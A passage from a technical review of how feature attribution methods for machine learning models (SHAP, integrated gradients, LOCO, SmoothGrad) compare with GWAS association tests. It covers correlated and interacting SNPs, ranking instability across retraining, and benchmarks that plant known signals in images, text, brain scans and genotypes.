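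Some importance measures give no credit for predictive power that features share. Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) retrains the model without a feature and measures how much predictive power it loses. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and a trait without noise, removing the causal SNP reduces the explained variance by only 19%, because the neighbour still explains the other 81%. Removing the neighbour has no effect. If the dataset contained an exact copy of the causal SNP, both would score zero, even though they would be the strongest hits in the GWAS. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that this is appropriate for choosing a small set of predictors, since a copy is dispensable, but not for finding all the features that carry a signal. It proposes transforming the features into independent ones before measuring importance, which makes the results depend on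 the chosen transformation.

### Why retraining can change the ranking

Neural networks start from random weights, and training can leave in place part of the initial difference between the weights of two correlated features. In a linear model with two features whose correlation is 0.9, gradient descent corrects the sum of the weights 19 times as fast as their difference. When it has removed 95% of the error in the sum, about 85% of the error in the difference remains. If training stops then, a network that started with a larger weight on a non-causal SNP than on the correlated causal SNP may still rank the non-causal SNP first. For most people, it would make nearly the same predictions as a network that started with a larger weight on the causal SNP.

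A new sample of people can also reverse the order, even in ordinary regression, which has no random start. In the earlier example, with 300,000 people, SNP A adds 0.02 to the trait and its neighbour B adds nothing. Regression gives B the larger weight in fewer than 1% of samples when the correlation between the SNPs is 0.9, and in about 22% when it is 0.99. The GWAS results also vary between samples, but for a given dataset they do not depend on a random seed. Whether a single network and the GWAS have the same top SNP can therefore depend partly on luck.

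Attributions to larger units may be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps of image classifiers can vary between training seeds. But when the researchers retrained two standard image networks with different seeds, the correlations they calculated from scores for whole image regions stayed stable.

### The Attribution Impossibility

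Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this kind of instability into a theorem. Their preprint concerns rankings of features and defines three desirable properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's score for it is higher.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that training can produce.
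- A ranking is complete if it orders every pair of features. This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the scores.

The theorem assumes the "Rashomon property", which means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model scores $j$ higher and another scores $k$ higher. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, so it is not faithful to the model that scores $k$ higher. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

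Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. This confirms the argument but cannot show that a particular dataset meets the assumption on which the argument mostly depends. They derive the assumption from symmetry. Suppose that exchanging $j$ and $k$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Then, for any model that scores the two features differently, exchanging its two inputs produces an equally accurate model with the scores reversed. If the training procedure also treats both features alike, each order of the scores should appear in half of the training runs.

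A causal SNP and its non-causal neighbour do not have this symmetry. Swapping the two inputs in a model based on the causal SNP makes the model slightly worse, and with enough data an unpenalised regression would reliably rank the causal SNP first. The claim in the preprint's abstract that ranking any collinear pair "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore broader than the result. The theorem requires only one model with the reversed order, so it would apply even if 99 of 100 training runs agreed. It would be more useful for a scientist to know how often the order changes.

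Caraker and colleagues measured how often models disagree about the order of correlated features, using a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and 569 samples. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. Two measurements of tumour cells, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and pairs of models disagreed about their order 48% of the time. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed order only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. In real loan data with correlations of up to 0.86, they found no unstable pairs. A strong correlation therefore makes the order unstable only if the features are also about equally important to the model.

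The design exaggerates the overall instability, as the preprint acknowledges, because each model had a different split into training and test data. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, compared with 23% when every model had the same training and test data. It is also unclear how different two effects must be before their order stays the same across models. Two simulations both had a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.2, but models disagreed in 48% of comparisons in one and in none in the other.

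The evidence for deep networks is weaker than for decision trees. The preprint argues that the theorem applies to a network whenever training makes one feature dominant in each correlated group and any feature in the group could become dominant, depending on the random starting weights. An extension based on the theory of very wide networks is only a conjecture. In an experiment with 20 small neural networks on the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable. Recalculating the SHAP values of one fixed network with different random samples made only 11% unstable, so most of the variation came from retraining. But only about 69% of the pairs belong to the same correlated group, so correlation within groups cannot explain all the instability. In a preliminary test with DistilBERT, a small language model, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable after five training runs. This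 test ranked words by attention weights rather than by SHAP values.

The proposed remedy is to average the scores of many retrained models and report a tie when two features remain indistinguishable. In simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced disagreements within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%, but for the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. The reported rate of zero for averages of 50 models is uninformative because the experiment had only 50 models, so every such average would contain all of them.

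Averaging over models makes a ranking more repeatable but not necessarily more correct. In the ridge example, every model trained on enough data gives the non-causal SNP a weight of about 0.31, so averaging a thousand of them would not change that weight. The average also does not describe the particular model that a hospital or laboratory uses.

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead try to learn from the data which features influence others. Their method removes links between variables that are independent given other variables, estimates the strength of the remaining causal paths and lowers the scores of features with weak paths to the outcome. For a causal SNP and its neighbour, this relies on the same information as a conditional association test, so it would have the same difficulty when the correlation is very high or the causal variant is missing from the data.

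### Interactions without marginal associations

Association tests can also miss features that matter. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent variables that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

$$Y = X_1 X_2$$

The outcome is +1 when the two features agree and −1 when they differ, so the two together determine it exactly. Either feature alone doesn't help predict it, because $E[Y \mid X_1] = X_1 E[X_2] = 0$ and the same holds for $X_2$. A GWAS that tested the features separately would find no association, however many people it included. This is a pure case of what geneticists call epistasis, where the effect of one variant depends on another.

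If a model has learned the product, both features receive attribution. The gradient with respect to $X_1$ is $X_2$, which always has an absolute value of 1. The Shapley value of each feature is $x_1x_2/2$, which averages to zero over the population but has a mean absolute value of 1/2. Neither score shows that the effect is an interaction or identifies the other feature involved, so an analyst would need a further test on the pair.

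An importance measure can favor one of the two features. *Explaining the data or explaining a model* (2020) trained XGBoost on the same problem, with the features coded as 0 and 1 and the outcome defined as 1 when they differ. Shapley values assigned importance to both features, but XGBoost's own importance score assigned it all to one. A decision tree has to split on one feature first, which brings no improvement by itself. All the improvement comes when the tree then splits on the second feature, so that feature gets the whole score.

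An interaction leaves no marginal association only if it is exactly balanced. Martin and Haufe illustrate the problem with the product of two independent features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and mistakenly state that each has zero importance alone. The average outcome is 1/4, but it rises to 1/2 when $X_1 = 1$ and falls to 0 when $X_1 = 0$. If the features are +1 or −1 instead, the interaction is balanced as long as both values of each feature are equally common. But if $X_2$ is +1 in 30% of people, $X_1$ has a correlation of −0.4 with the outcome, and if $X_2$ is +1 in 70%, the correlation is +0.4. A GWAS could then detect $X_1$, but the direction of its apparent effect would depend on how common the other variant is in that population.

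This suggests that perfectly hidden interactions are rare among SNPs, because a SNP's two letters seldom have exactly the frequencies needed. *On Explaining Confounding Bias* (2022) also considers them uncommon in real datasets, and cites the success of feature selection methods that ignore them. That evidence is indirect, because a method can predict well while missing many small interactions. A GWAS can also miss partly hidden interactions, because their marginal associations may be too weak to pass its threshold.

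Pairs can be tested directly, but half a million SNPs form about 125 billion pairs, and the usual correction for multiple testing would lower the required p-value to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Pairwise tests would still miss some interactions. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyses an outcome that depends on whether an odd number of three binary features equal 1. If any one of the three is unknown, the prediction stays at 1/2, so neither single features nor pairs contain any information about the outcome. All three get Shapley values of 1/6 or −1/6, but only if the model has learned the full pattern. The pattern is difficult both to learn and to test for because no smaller part of it improves the prediction. Experiments with planted signals are needed to test whether networks recover epistasis from real genotypes.

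### What the SAP implies for interactions

The SAP requires a score of zero for both features in $Y = X_1X_2$, because neither is associated with the outcome by itself. Activation patterns meet this requirement, because the covariance of $X_1$ with $X_1X_2$ is zero. Applying the SAP strictly would mean counting the discovery of a real interaction as two false positives.

Haufe and colleagues name finding interactions that association tests miss as one of the purposes of attribution. Their example is a disease that depends on a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors, which classical statistics might miss and a machine learning model might use. They also call the SAP a necessary condition for serving such purposes. If the SAP applies to one feature at a time, these two claims cannot both hold for interactions without marginal associations.

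In their work on linear benchmarks, Wilming and colleagues chose the SAP's one-feature definition because researchers can test it on real data with standard statistics. They acknowledge that a definition based on how the data arose would be more fundamental, but that knowledge is hard to obtain. In a later theoretical paper, they add that settings with interactions still need a clear definition of importance. On this reading, the SAP is a sound rule for benchmarks that exclude pure interactions.

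Martin and Haufe say that one-feature importance is not enough. They restate the SAP in terms of the causal graph, so that a feature must get zero if the graph contains no path that could carry an association between it and the outcome. In the product example, both features have arrows to $Y$, so both may receive scores. They are independent of $Y$ because of an exact numerical balance, not because of the graph's structure. Their cc-Shapley values are $x_1x_2/2$, the same as their ordinary Shapley values. Breakfast in the diabetes example still gets zero.

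The revised SAP keeps interactions and excludes suppressors. But a geneticist searching for unknown variants might start with a graph that has an arrow from every SNP to the trait, and the revised SAP would then exclude no SNPs.

A weaker rule might accept any feature that is associated with the outcome once other features are known. It would accept both features in an interaction, but also every suppressor. For example, it would accept carbohydrate, which predicts diabetes once the doctor knows the glucose value.

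### Separating overlap from interaction

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, offer a way to tell these cases apart without a causal graph. They measure the predictive power $v$ of a set of features as the variance in the outcome that the best possible model can explain with them. They then fit an additive model, which adds a function of feature $j$ to a function of all the other features. Whatever the full model predicts beyond this is the pure interaction, $h$. The LOCO score becomes

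$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = v(j) + \mathrm{Var}(h) - \mathrm{Dep}$$

where $v(j)$ is the power of the feature alone and $\mathrm{Dep}$ is the contribution of dependence between the features. This term is positive when features duplicate each other. It is negative when their dependence improves the prediction, as with a suppressor. The formula gives the following values for SNPs from the earlier examples, as shares of the variance in the outcome. For the suppressor, the outcome is the causal variant that is missing from the dataset.

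| Feature | Alone | Interaction | Effect of dependence | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal SNP whose neighbour has a correlation of 0.9 with it | 1 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| The non-causal neighbour | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Either feature in $Y = X_1X_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suppressor SNP | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Neither the suppressor nor the interacting feature has predictive power alone, but both have a positive LOCO score. An additive model can use the suppressor but not the interaction.

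Without this decomposition, an interaction between features and the overlap between them can cancel out unnoticed. König and colleagues compare an outcome that is the sum of two independent features with the outcome $X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$, where the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it. In the second case, the interaction adds about 26% of the variance and the overlap removes the same amount. An analyst who measured only the predictive power of each set of features could not distinguish the two cases.

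*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) similarly divides LOCO into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. It also identifies which other features contribute to each part, which could help find a SNP's partner. But its synergistic part combines interactions with dependence between features that improves prediction, so a suppressor and an interaction partner can look alike. Both decompositions describe predictive power in the data rather than how one trained network works, and both depend on how well the fitted models capture the data. With half a million SNPs, an analyst would have to apply them to a short list of candidates or to blocks of SNPs.

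### Reading agreement and disagreement

Because of suppression, redundancy and interaction, the same combination of attribution score and GWAS result can have several causes. The table lists the main causes for SNPs, with checks that can help tell them apart.

| Pattern | Compatible explanations | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| High score and significant GWAS result | The SNP affects the trait; it is correlated with a causal variant; differences in ancestry mislead both analyses | Regression that includes neighbouring SNPs and ancestry; experiments |
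| High score but no significant GWAS result | Suppressor; interaction; a real association too weak for the threshold; noise that the model has fitted; stronger signals that rank lower because correlated SNPs share them | Accuracy on new data; comparison with an additive model; a larger GWAS |
| Low score but significant GWAS result | The model uses a neighbour or splits the credit; the model did not learn the signal; the choice of baseline lowers the score; ancestry misleads the GWAS but not the model | Total score for the block; retraining without the block; a different baseline |
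| Low score and no significant GWAS result | No effect; an effect too weak for both methods; an interaction that the model did not learn | A larger sample; direct tests of interactions |
| Same region but different top SNPs | Both SNPs carry one signal, and either or neither is causal; the region contains several causal variants | Conditional regression; fine-mapping |
| Ranking changes between training runs | Correlated SNPs of similar importance; too little data or unstable training; random error in the estimated scores | Repeated scoring of one fixed model; averages over retrained models |

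## Tests with signals planted in images, text and brain scans

Researchers can rarely tell from real data which explanation of a high or low score is right. They can find out by generating examples in which only the features they choose differ between the classes and so carry the signal. They train a model until it classifies new examples well, then compare its attributions with the chosen features.

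### The linear benchmark

Wilming and colleagues introduced an early test of this kind with suppressors in 2022. Each image has 8 × 8 pixels and is a sum of three parts:

$$x = \lambda_1 a\,y + \lambda_2 d\,\rho + \lambda_3 \eta$$

Here $y$ is the class, +1 or −1, and $a$ is the signal pattern, which occupies the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor pattern $d$ occupies the upper left and upper right corners, and its strength $\rho$ is a random number unrelated to the class. The noise $\eta$ affects all pixels. The upper right corner acts as a suppressor for the upper left, and any importance assigned to the right half of the image is a false positive.

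They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which are the best possible models for these data. Their main measure was the probability that a random informative pixel scores higher than a random uninformative one, so 0.5 is chance. At the strongest signal, the classifiers and the activation patterns were both almost perfect, while LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6. Permutation importance even scored the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, higher than the lower left corner, which contains only the signal.

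The calculations with two features had predicted such errors, and the benchmark confirmed that they occur in trained models with 64 features. But the benchmark included only linear problems, which don't require a deep network.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems. They generated 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each combination of task and background. The signal is a T or L shape made of four square blocks (a tetromino).

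| Task | Difference between the classes | Information in a single pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background | Its average brightness |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, but they change the contrast of the background | The spread of its values |
| Translation-rotation | A T or an L anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations | Almost none |
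| XOR | Both shapes in every image: both brighter or both darker in one class, one of each in the other | None |

The XOR task is the image version of the interaction $Y = X_1X_2$. Clark and colleagues describe its answer key as equivalent to the linear benchmark's, which contains only features associated with the outcome. Single pixels in the XOR task are not associated with the outcome, but the key still makes sense because the shapes determine the class by construction.

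Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise (independent in every pixel), smoothed noise, and greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a pixel just outside the shape roughly shows the background inside it, which makes that pixel a suppressor.

Clark and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network, a multi-layer perceptron and a convolutional network. They emphasised two measures:

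- Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on the answer key. It does not drop if a model uses only part of the key.
- Earth mover's distance treats the importance as a heap of earth and measures how far it would have to move, on average, to match the key. They divide this distance by the largest distance in the image and subtract the result from 1. An average distance of 9 pixels gives a score of about 0.90.

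No method was best overall. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which marks abrupt changes in brightness and does not use the model, beat nearly all the methods in the translation-rotation and XOR tasks. It probably did well because smoothed noise contains few sharp edges, while the tetrominoes have clear outlines. A good match with the key therefore does not prove that an attribution describes the model, and a method should at least beat such filters.

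Two models with similarly high accuracy could also produce very different attributions. In the translation-rotation task on smoothed backgrounds, the perceptron classified 99.5% of test images correctly and the convolutional network 100%, but with some methods the convolutional network's attributions matched the key much better than the perceptron's.

Most scores were lower on smoothed backgrounds than on white noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors, but the strength of the signal also differed between the two backgrounds in every task except XOR. They set it separately for each background so that the models could solve the task. In the translation-rotation task, for example, the weight of the shape was 0.575 on white noise and 0.375 on smoothed noise.

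Gjølbye and colleagues, who developed PatternLocal, later ran a better-controlled comparison. They kept the signal's weight at 0.2 in a small version of the XOR task and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Every method's errors grew except PatternLocal's, which stayed stable. This supports the explanation that suppressors caused much of the difference.

### Gendered words in sentences

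In text, researchers can plant a signal by changing a few words. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries of well-known books and wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each. The model has to identify the version. In one dataset, they changed only the words that refer to the subject, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Aunt". In the other, they changed all gendered words, so "Aunt" also became "Uncle". The remaining words are the same in every version, so they give no information about which version it is.

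The tests used BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text, after retraining different parts for this task. Integrated gradients was the best attribution method for every version of BERT. But when only the subject's words differed, most methods assigned less than a quarter of the total importance to the altered words, although the retrained models were 90% to 99% accurate.

The covariance between each word and the class, calculated without any model, beat all the attribution methods. It works well here because individual words such as "she" and "he" are strongly associated with the class, but it would find nothing in the XOR task.

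Wilming and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance to gender stereotypes that BERT learned in pre-training. The scores improved when they retrained the embeddings, the layer that turns words into numbers. Scores were also higher for a small model with no pre-training, but that model has only one attention layer, so its size could explain the difference too.

Retraining more of the model did not always improve the attributions either. In the dataset with all gendered words altered, retraining only the embeddings gave better attributions than retraining the attention layers as well, although both models were more than 99% accurate.

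### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Brain scans offer a more realistic background. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, used MRI slices from 1,007 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that become more common as the brain ages. All the lesions in a slice are either round or irregular, and the network has to tell which. The classes depend on the compactness of a lesion with area $A$ and perimeter $p$:

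$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle has a compactness of 1. Round lesions have values above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. The lesion pixels are the ground truth for checking attributions, and brain tissue outside them can act as a suppressor.

Oliveira and colleagues started from networks that had learned to classify ordinary photographs or to identify a person's sex from an MRI slice. They then retrained the networks to recognise the lesions, changing anything from one block of layers to the whole network. All but the least retrained networks were more than 90% accurate. In the example they show, most attribution methods highlighted most of the lesions, especially after extensive retraining, but usually missed some.

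An attribution that misses a lesion is not necessarily wrong. All the lesions in a slice have the same type, so a network could classify the slice from just one of them. The study's measure takes as many top-ranked pixels as there are lesion pixels and counts how many lie inside lesions. If a network used only one of four equally large lesions, a perfectly faithful attribution might score only about 25% on this measure, plus any lesion pixels it included by chance, while importance mass accuracy would give it 100%.

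The networks pre-trained on photographs were more accurate, but those pre-trained on brain scans gave better attributions at the same accuracy. The study's preprint, *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), reports this advantage for every attribution method. It also found a strong correlation between a network's accuracy and the quality of its attributions, though accuracy does not guarantee good attributions.

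### How PatternLocal performed

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on tetrominoes and on artificial lesions. With the perceptron, it did much better than all other methods in the XOR task. In the translation-rotation task, it was also best on white noise, but the edge filters did as well or better on smoothed noise.

The lesion test used slices of 128 × 128 pixels and a convolutional network with more than 90% accuracy. PatternLocal and LIME assigned importance to superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, while the other methods scored single pixels. The table shows average errors, so lower values are better. The distance is the earth mover's distance as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. The columns for high scores include only areas whose importance exceeded 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

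| Method | Distance, whole map | Importance outside lesions, whole map | Distance, high scores | Importance outside lesions, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 89.8% | 0.158 | 55.4% |
| Saliency | 0.124 | 93.3% | 0.171 | 80.4% |
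| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 95.6% | 0.185 | 100.0% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 95.0% | 0.276 | 100.0% |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than the gradient methods and both edge filters. Its importance would have to move about 30 pixels on average to match the lesions, compared with 18 for integrated gradients. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that many moderately important superpixels caused the poor result, and they consider it more realistic to compare the high scores. On that basis, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but 83% of its importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, though the results varied greatly between slices. Gjølbye and colleagues' conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" across both benchmarks is therefore too strong.

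Comparing superpixel-based methods with pixel-based ones is complicated. A superpixel often covers both lesion and healthy tissue, so some of its importance has to fall outside the lesion. A pixel-based method may give only a few pixels an importance above 0.9, and these can all lie inside a lesion in one slice and all outside in the next.

PatternLocal also had an advantage that it would lack in a real study. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that brought its results closest to the answer key on a separate set of images, but a scientist looking for unknown lesions has no such key. PatternLocal had four settings to tune this way, while saliency and DeepLIFT had none.

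### When the answer key is fair

A poor match counts against an attribution method only if the model has learned the signal. When the linear benchmark contained no signal, the classifiers could only guess, and every attribution method performed at chance. Clark and colleagues therefore required a test accuracy of at least 80%, and Gjølbye and colleagues required 90%. Clark and colleagues also scored only images that all the relevant models had classified correctly. That rule alone would be too weak, since a model that guesses between two classes is right half the time.

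An average accuracy can also hide failed models. The small text model in *GECOBench* averaged 85.1% on the harder dataset, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points over five training runs. A spread that large requires at least one run below 75%. Poor attributions from that run could be due to the model's poor learning.

Requiring high accuracy can also make the test easier. To reach 80% accuracy in the translation-rotation task, Clark and colleagues had to make the tetrominoes very conspicuous. They warn that objects in realistic images usually stand out much less.

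An accurate model may also have used an accidental clue outside the answer key, in which case a correct attribution will look like a false positive. In *GECOBench*, changing "she" to "they" also changes "touches" to "touch". The verb then helps to identify the class, so a fair key has to include it. *XAI-TRIS* blurs the edges of the tetrominoes but cuts the blur off at 5% of its maximum, which gives the signal a definite boundary.

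A model can also ignore part of the key. In the linear tetromino task, the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L, so a model can succeed by looking at only one of the two places. Clark and colleagues include both places in the key for every image and prefer measures that do not heavily penalise a model for using only one. In the XOR task, however, a model has to use both shapes.

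The best model uses suppressors, but the answer key excludes them. Scores against the key therefore measure whether attributions pick out features associated with the outcome, rather than whether they are faithful to the model, and Wilming and colleagues expect no method to score perfectly. A linear classifier's weights show whether it uses a background pixel. If the model is a deep network, a false positive on that pixel could come from a real suppressor or from an error in the attribution, and the answer key cannot be used to tell which.

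### What a failure or a success implies

One reproducible counterexample from a test with planted signals can refute the claim that a high score always indicates an association with the outcome, especially when the model is accurate and has plenty of data. Haufe and colleagues argue that such tests, along with theoretical analysis, should be part of the standard assessment of attribution methods. The tests cannot measure how often false positives occur in real studies, because the researchers choose the signal strength and how much noise the features share.

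Methods that did well in one test did not always do well in another. PatternNet, which estimates activation patterns inside a neural network, was nearly perfect in the linear benchmark. In *XAI-TRIS*, it did best in the XOR task with the perceptron, where both shapes are always in the same places, but it did worse when the shapes moved. The Laplace filter beat most attribution methods on tetrominoes with sharp edges, but none of its highest scores fell on the diffuse brain lesions.

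These results depended on whether the signal was linear, stayed in one place or had sharp edges. A scientist would need to know the form of the signal and how noise is correlated across features to tell which result applies to a new disease. Planting signals in real scans or genotypes preserves the correlations between features, which makes the test more relevant. But the researchers still choose the form and strength of the signal, and the real causes of the disease may differ in both.

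## Tests with signals planted in human genotypes

Reynolds and Pan planted signals in genotypes from UK Biobank by adding 400 artificial SNPs to the more than half a million real ones. They trained a network to predict height from all the SNPs and checked how many of the artificial ones ranked near the top. They trained a second network to estimate how many top-ranked SNPs were noise, and ten more to see how much the scores changed with retraining.

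### Four kinds of planted SNP

The 400 SNPs fall into four groups of 100:

- Additive: every copy of the rarer letter goes with the same change in average height.
- Dominant: one copy goes with the same change as two.
- Recessive: only people with two copies differ from the rest.
- Epistatic: the SNPs form 50 pairs, and only the combination of the two genotypes is associated with height.

To make a SNP, Reynolds and Pan started from each person's height $y$, adjusted for age and sex and rescaled to a variance of 1, and calculated

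$$z = \rho y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$$

where $e$ is random noise and $\rho$ is a target correlation between 0.018 and 0.070. They then cut $z$ into the genotypes 0, 1 and 2 so that the rarer letter had a chosen frequency between 5% and 20%. For dominant SNPs, they linked height to having at least one copy, and for recessive SNPs to having two. For an epistatic pair A and B, they used the product

$$H = (g_A - 2p_A)(g_B - 2p_B)$$

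where $g$ is a genotype and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer letter, so each bracket is the difference from the average genotype. They adjusted B until $H$ had roughly the target correlation with height, and kept each SNP's own correlation below 0.01. In such a pair, the two rarer letters occur together more often in tall people than in short people, or the reverse.

### How many planted SNPs the rankings recovered

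Recall is the share of planted SNPs of one type that appear among the top-ranked SNPs. The table shows recall in the top 1% (5,530 SNPs). A random ranking would have a recall of about 0.01.

| Ranking | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Epistatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Saliency with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
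| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| GWAS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT, which use the same baseline as integrated gradients, differed from it by at most 0.01 in every column.

The perfect recall for additive SNPs is little evidence of how well the methods find weak signals. The training set contained about 264,000 people, so a SNP with a correlation of 0.018 with height would have an expected chi-square of about 86. The true values are probably lower, because cutting $z$ into three genotypes weakens the correlation. For the weakest target, the expected chi-square is then about 29 if the rarer letter has a frequency of 5% and about 57 if it has a frequency of 20%, compared with the usual GWAS threshold of just under 30. For a SNP in the middle of the target range, it would be about 170 to 340. An ordinary GWAS would therefore find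 nearly all the additive SNPs, so the test cannot show which attribution method is best at finding SNPs that a GWAS would miss.

The GWAS failed on recessive SNPs mainly because of how it codes genotypes. It fits a straight line through 0, 1 and 2 copies, but in a recessive SNP the first copy makes no difference. In a randomly mating population, the share of the signal that this line captures is

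$$\frac{\text{chi-square of the additive test}}{\text{chi-square of a recessive test}} \approx \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This share is 18% for a letter with a frequency of 10%. For a dominant SNP with a frequency of 6%, it is 97%. An analyst who suspects recessive effects can run a second GWAS that codes people with two copies as 1 and everyone else as 0, which would have been a fairer comparison for the networks. The networks' advantage also shrank in longer lists. In the top 10% of SNPs, recall for recessive SNPs was 0.44 for the GWAS and 0.44 to 0.56 for the attribution methods.

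Epistatic SNPs give the clearest evidence that a network can find something an ordinary GWAS misses. The GWAS ranked only 7 of the 100 epistatic SNPs in its top 20%, fewer than a random ranking would. Their separate associations must therefore have been very weak, even though the limit of 0.01 on each SNP's own correlation allowed a chi-square of up to 26. The network had to use the combinations to find them.

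The model learned only some of the pairs, however. Saliency's recall for epistatic SNPs rose from 0.20 in the top 1% to 0.28 in the top 10%, about what would be expected if the remaining epistatic SNPs were ranked at random. A direct test of every pair might have done much better. If the planted pairs reached their target correlations, the right interaction test would give the weakest pair an expected chi-square of about 86, well above the threshold of about 53 after correcting for more than 100 billion pairs. Such a search takes a lot of computation, but it would probably find nearly all 50 pairs and would also show which SNPs belong together, which attribution scores for single SNPs do not.

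The article does not report how accurately the networks predicted height, so a planted SNP's low rank could be due to either the network or the attribution method. The results also come from a single network with 100 SNPs of each type, so small differences in recall could be due to chance.

### What SmoothGrad changes

SmoothGrad adds random noise to an input several times and averages the attributions of the noisy copies:

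$$\hat{A}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A_j(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of noisy copies and $\varepsilon_k$ is normally distributed noise. A network's gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs, and averaging is meant to smooth out these changes. With genotypes, the noisy copies contain values no person can have, such as 0.37 copies of a letter.

SmoothGrad raised overall recall in the top 1% from about 0.40 to 0.61 for the three methods that use a baseline, but only from 0.585 to 0.588 for saliency. Reynolds and Pan attribute the gains to less noisy gradients. If that were the main reason, saliency should have improved too, because it is just the gradient.

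The common-genotype baseline offers another explanation. Only 10% to 14% of people carry the rarer letter of a planted dominant SNP. With integrated gradients, everybody else has a score of zero for that SNP, which pulls down its average. Suppose a linear network gives a SNP the weight $w$, and its rarer letter has frequency $p$. As long as having no copies is the most common genotype, the rankings depend on frequency as follows:

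| Ranking | Score in proportion to | Score at $p$ = 6%, relative to a SNP with the same weight at $p$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | $\lvert w\rvert$ | 100% |
| GWAS (square root of the chi-square, with $w$ as the true effect) | $\lvert w\rvert\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$ | 52% |
| Integrated gradients | $2p\lvert w\rvert$ | 20% |

Recall for dominant SNPs follows the same order: 0.99 for saliency, 0.83 for the GWAS and 0.39 for integrated gradients.

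SmoothGrad would reduce this disadvantage even if it did not improve the gradients. Adding noise to a person's genotype value makes it differ from the baseline. Positive and negative noise would cancel out in an average over very many copies, but with $n$ copies and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical score of about $|w|\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ remains. This score depends on the weight and not on how common the letter is, so the ranking becomes more like saliency's. This explanation is an inference from the formulas and the pattern of results. Researchers could test it by repeating the ranking with another baseline, such as the average genotype.

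A low score for a rare variant isn't necessarily a mistake, because it accounts for less of the variation in a population than a common variant with the same effect per copy. A researcher who wants to know which SNPs explain most of the differences in height may prefer a score that takes frequency into account, but one looking for biological mechanisms may not.

### Decoys and precision

Recall does not show how many other top-ranked SNPs are false positives. Reynolds and Pan estimated this with decoys. They made one shuffled copy of every real SNP, which gave each person somebody else's genotype, and trained a network on the real SNPs and the decoys together. A decoy can get a high score only by chance. If real SNPs with no association reach the top as often as decoys do, the number of decoys there estimates the number of false positives among the real SNPs:

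$$\text{precision}_K = 1 - \frac{\text{decoys in the top } K}{\text{real SNPs in the top } K}$$

For saliency, the top 1% contained about 10,800 real SNPs and 900 decoys, which gives a precision of 0.92. The other three methods had a precision of about 0.77, or 0.85 with SmoothGrad. In the top 20%, precision fell to 0.36 for saliency and 0.24 for the others without SmoothGrad, so most of the real SNPs in these lists ranked no better than noise.

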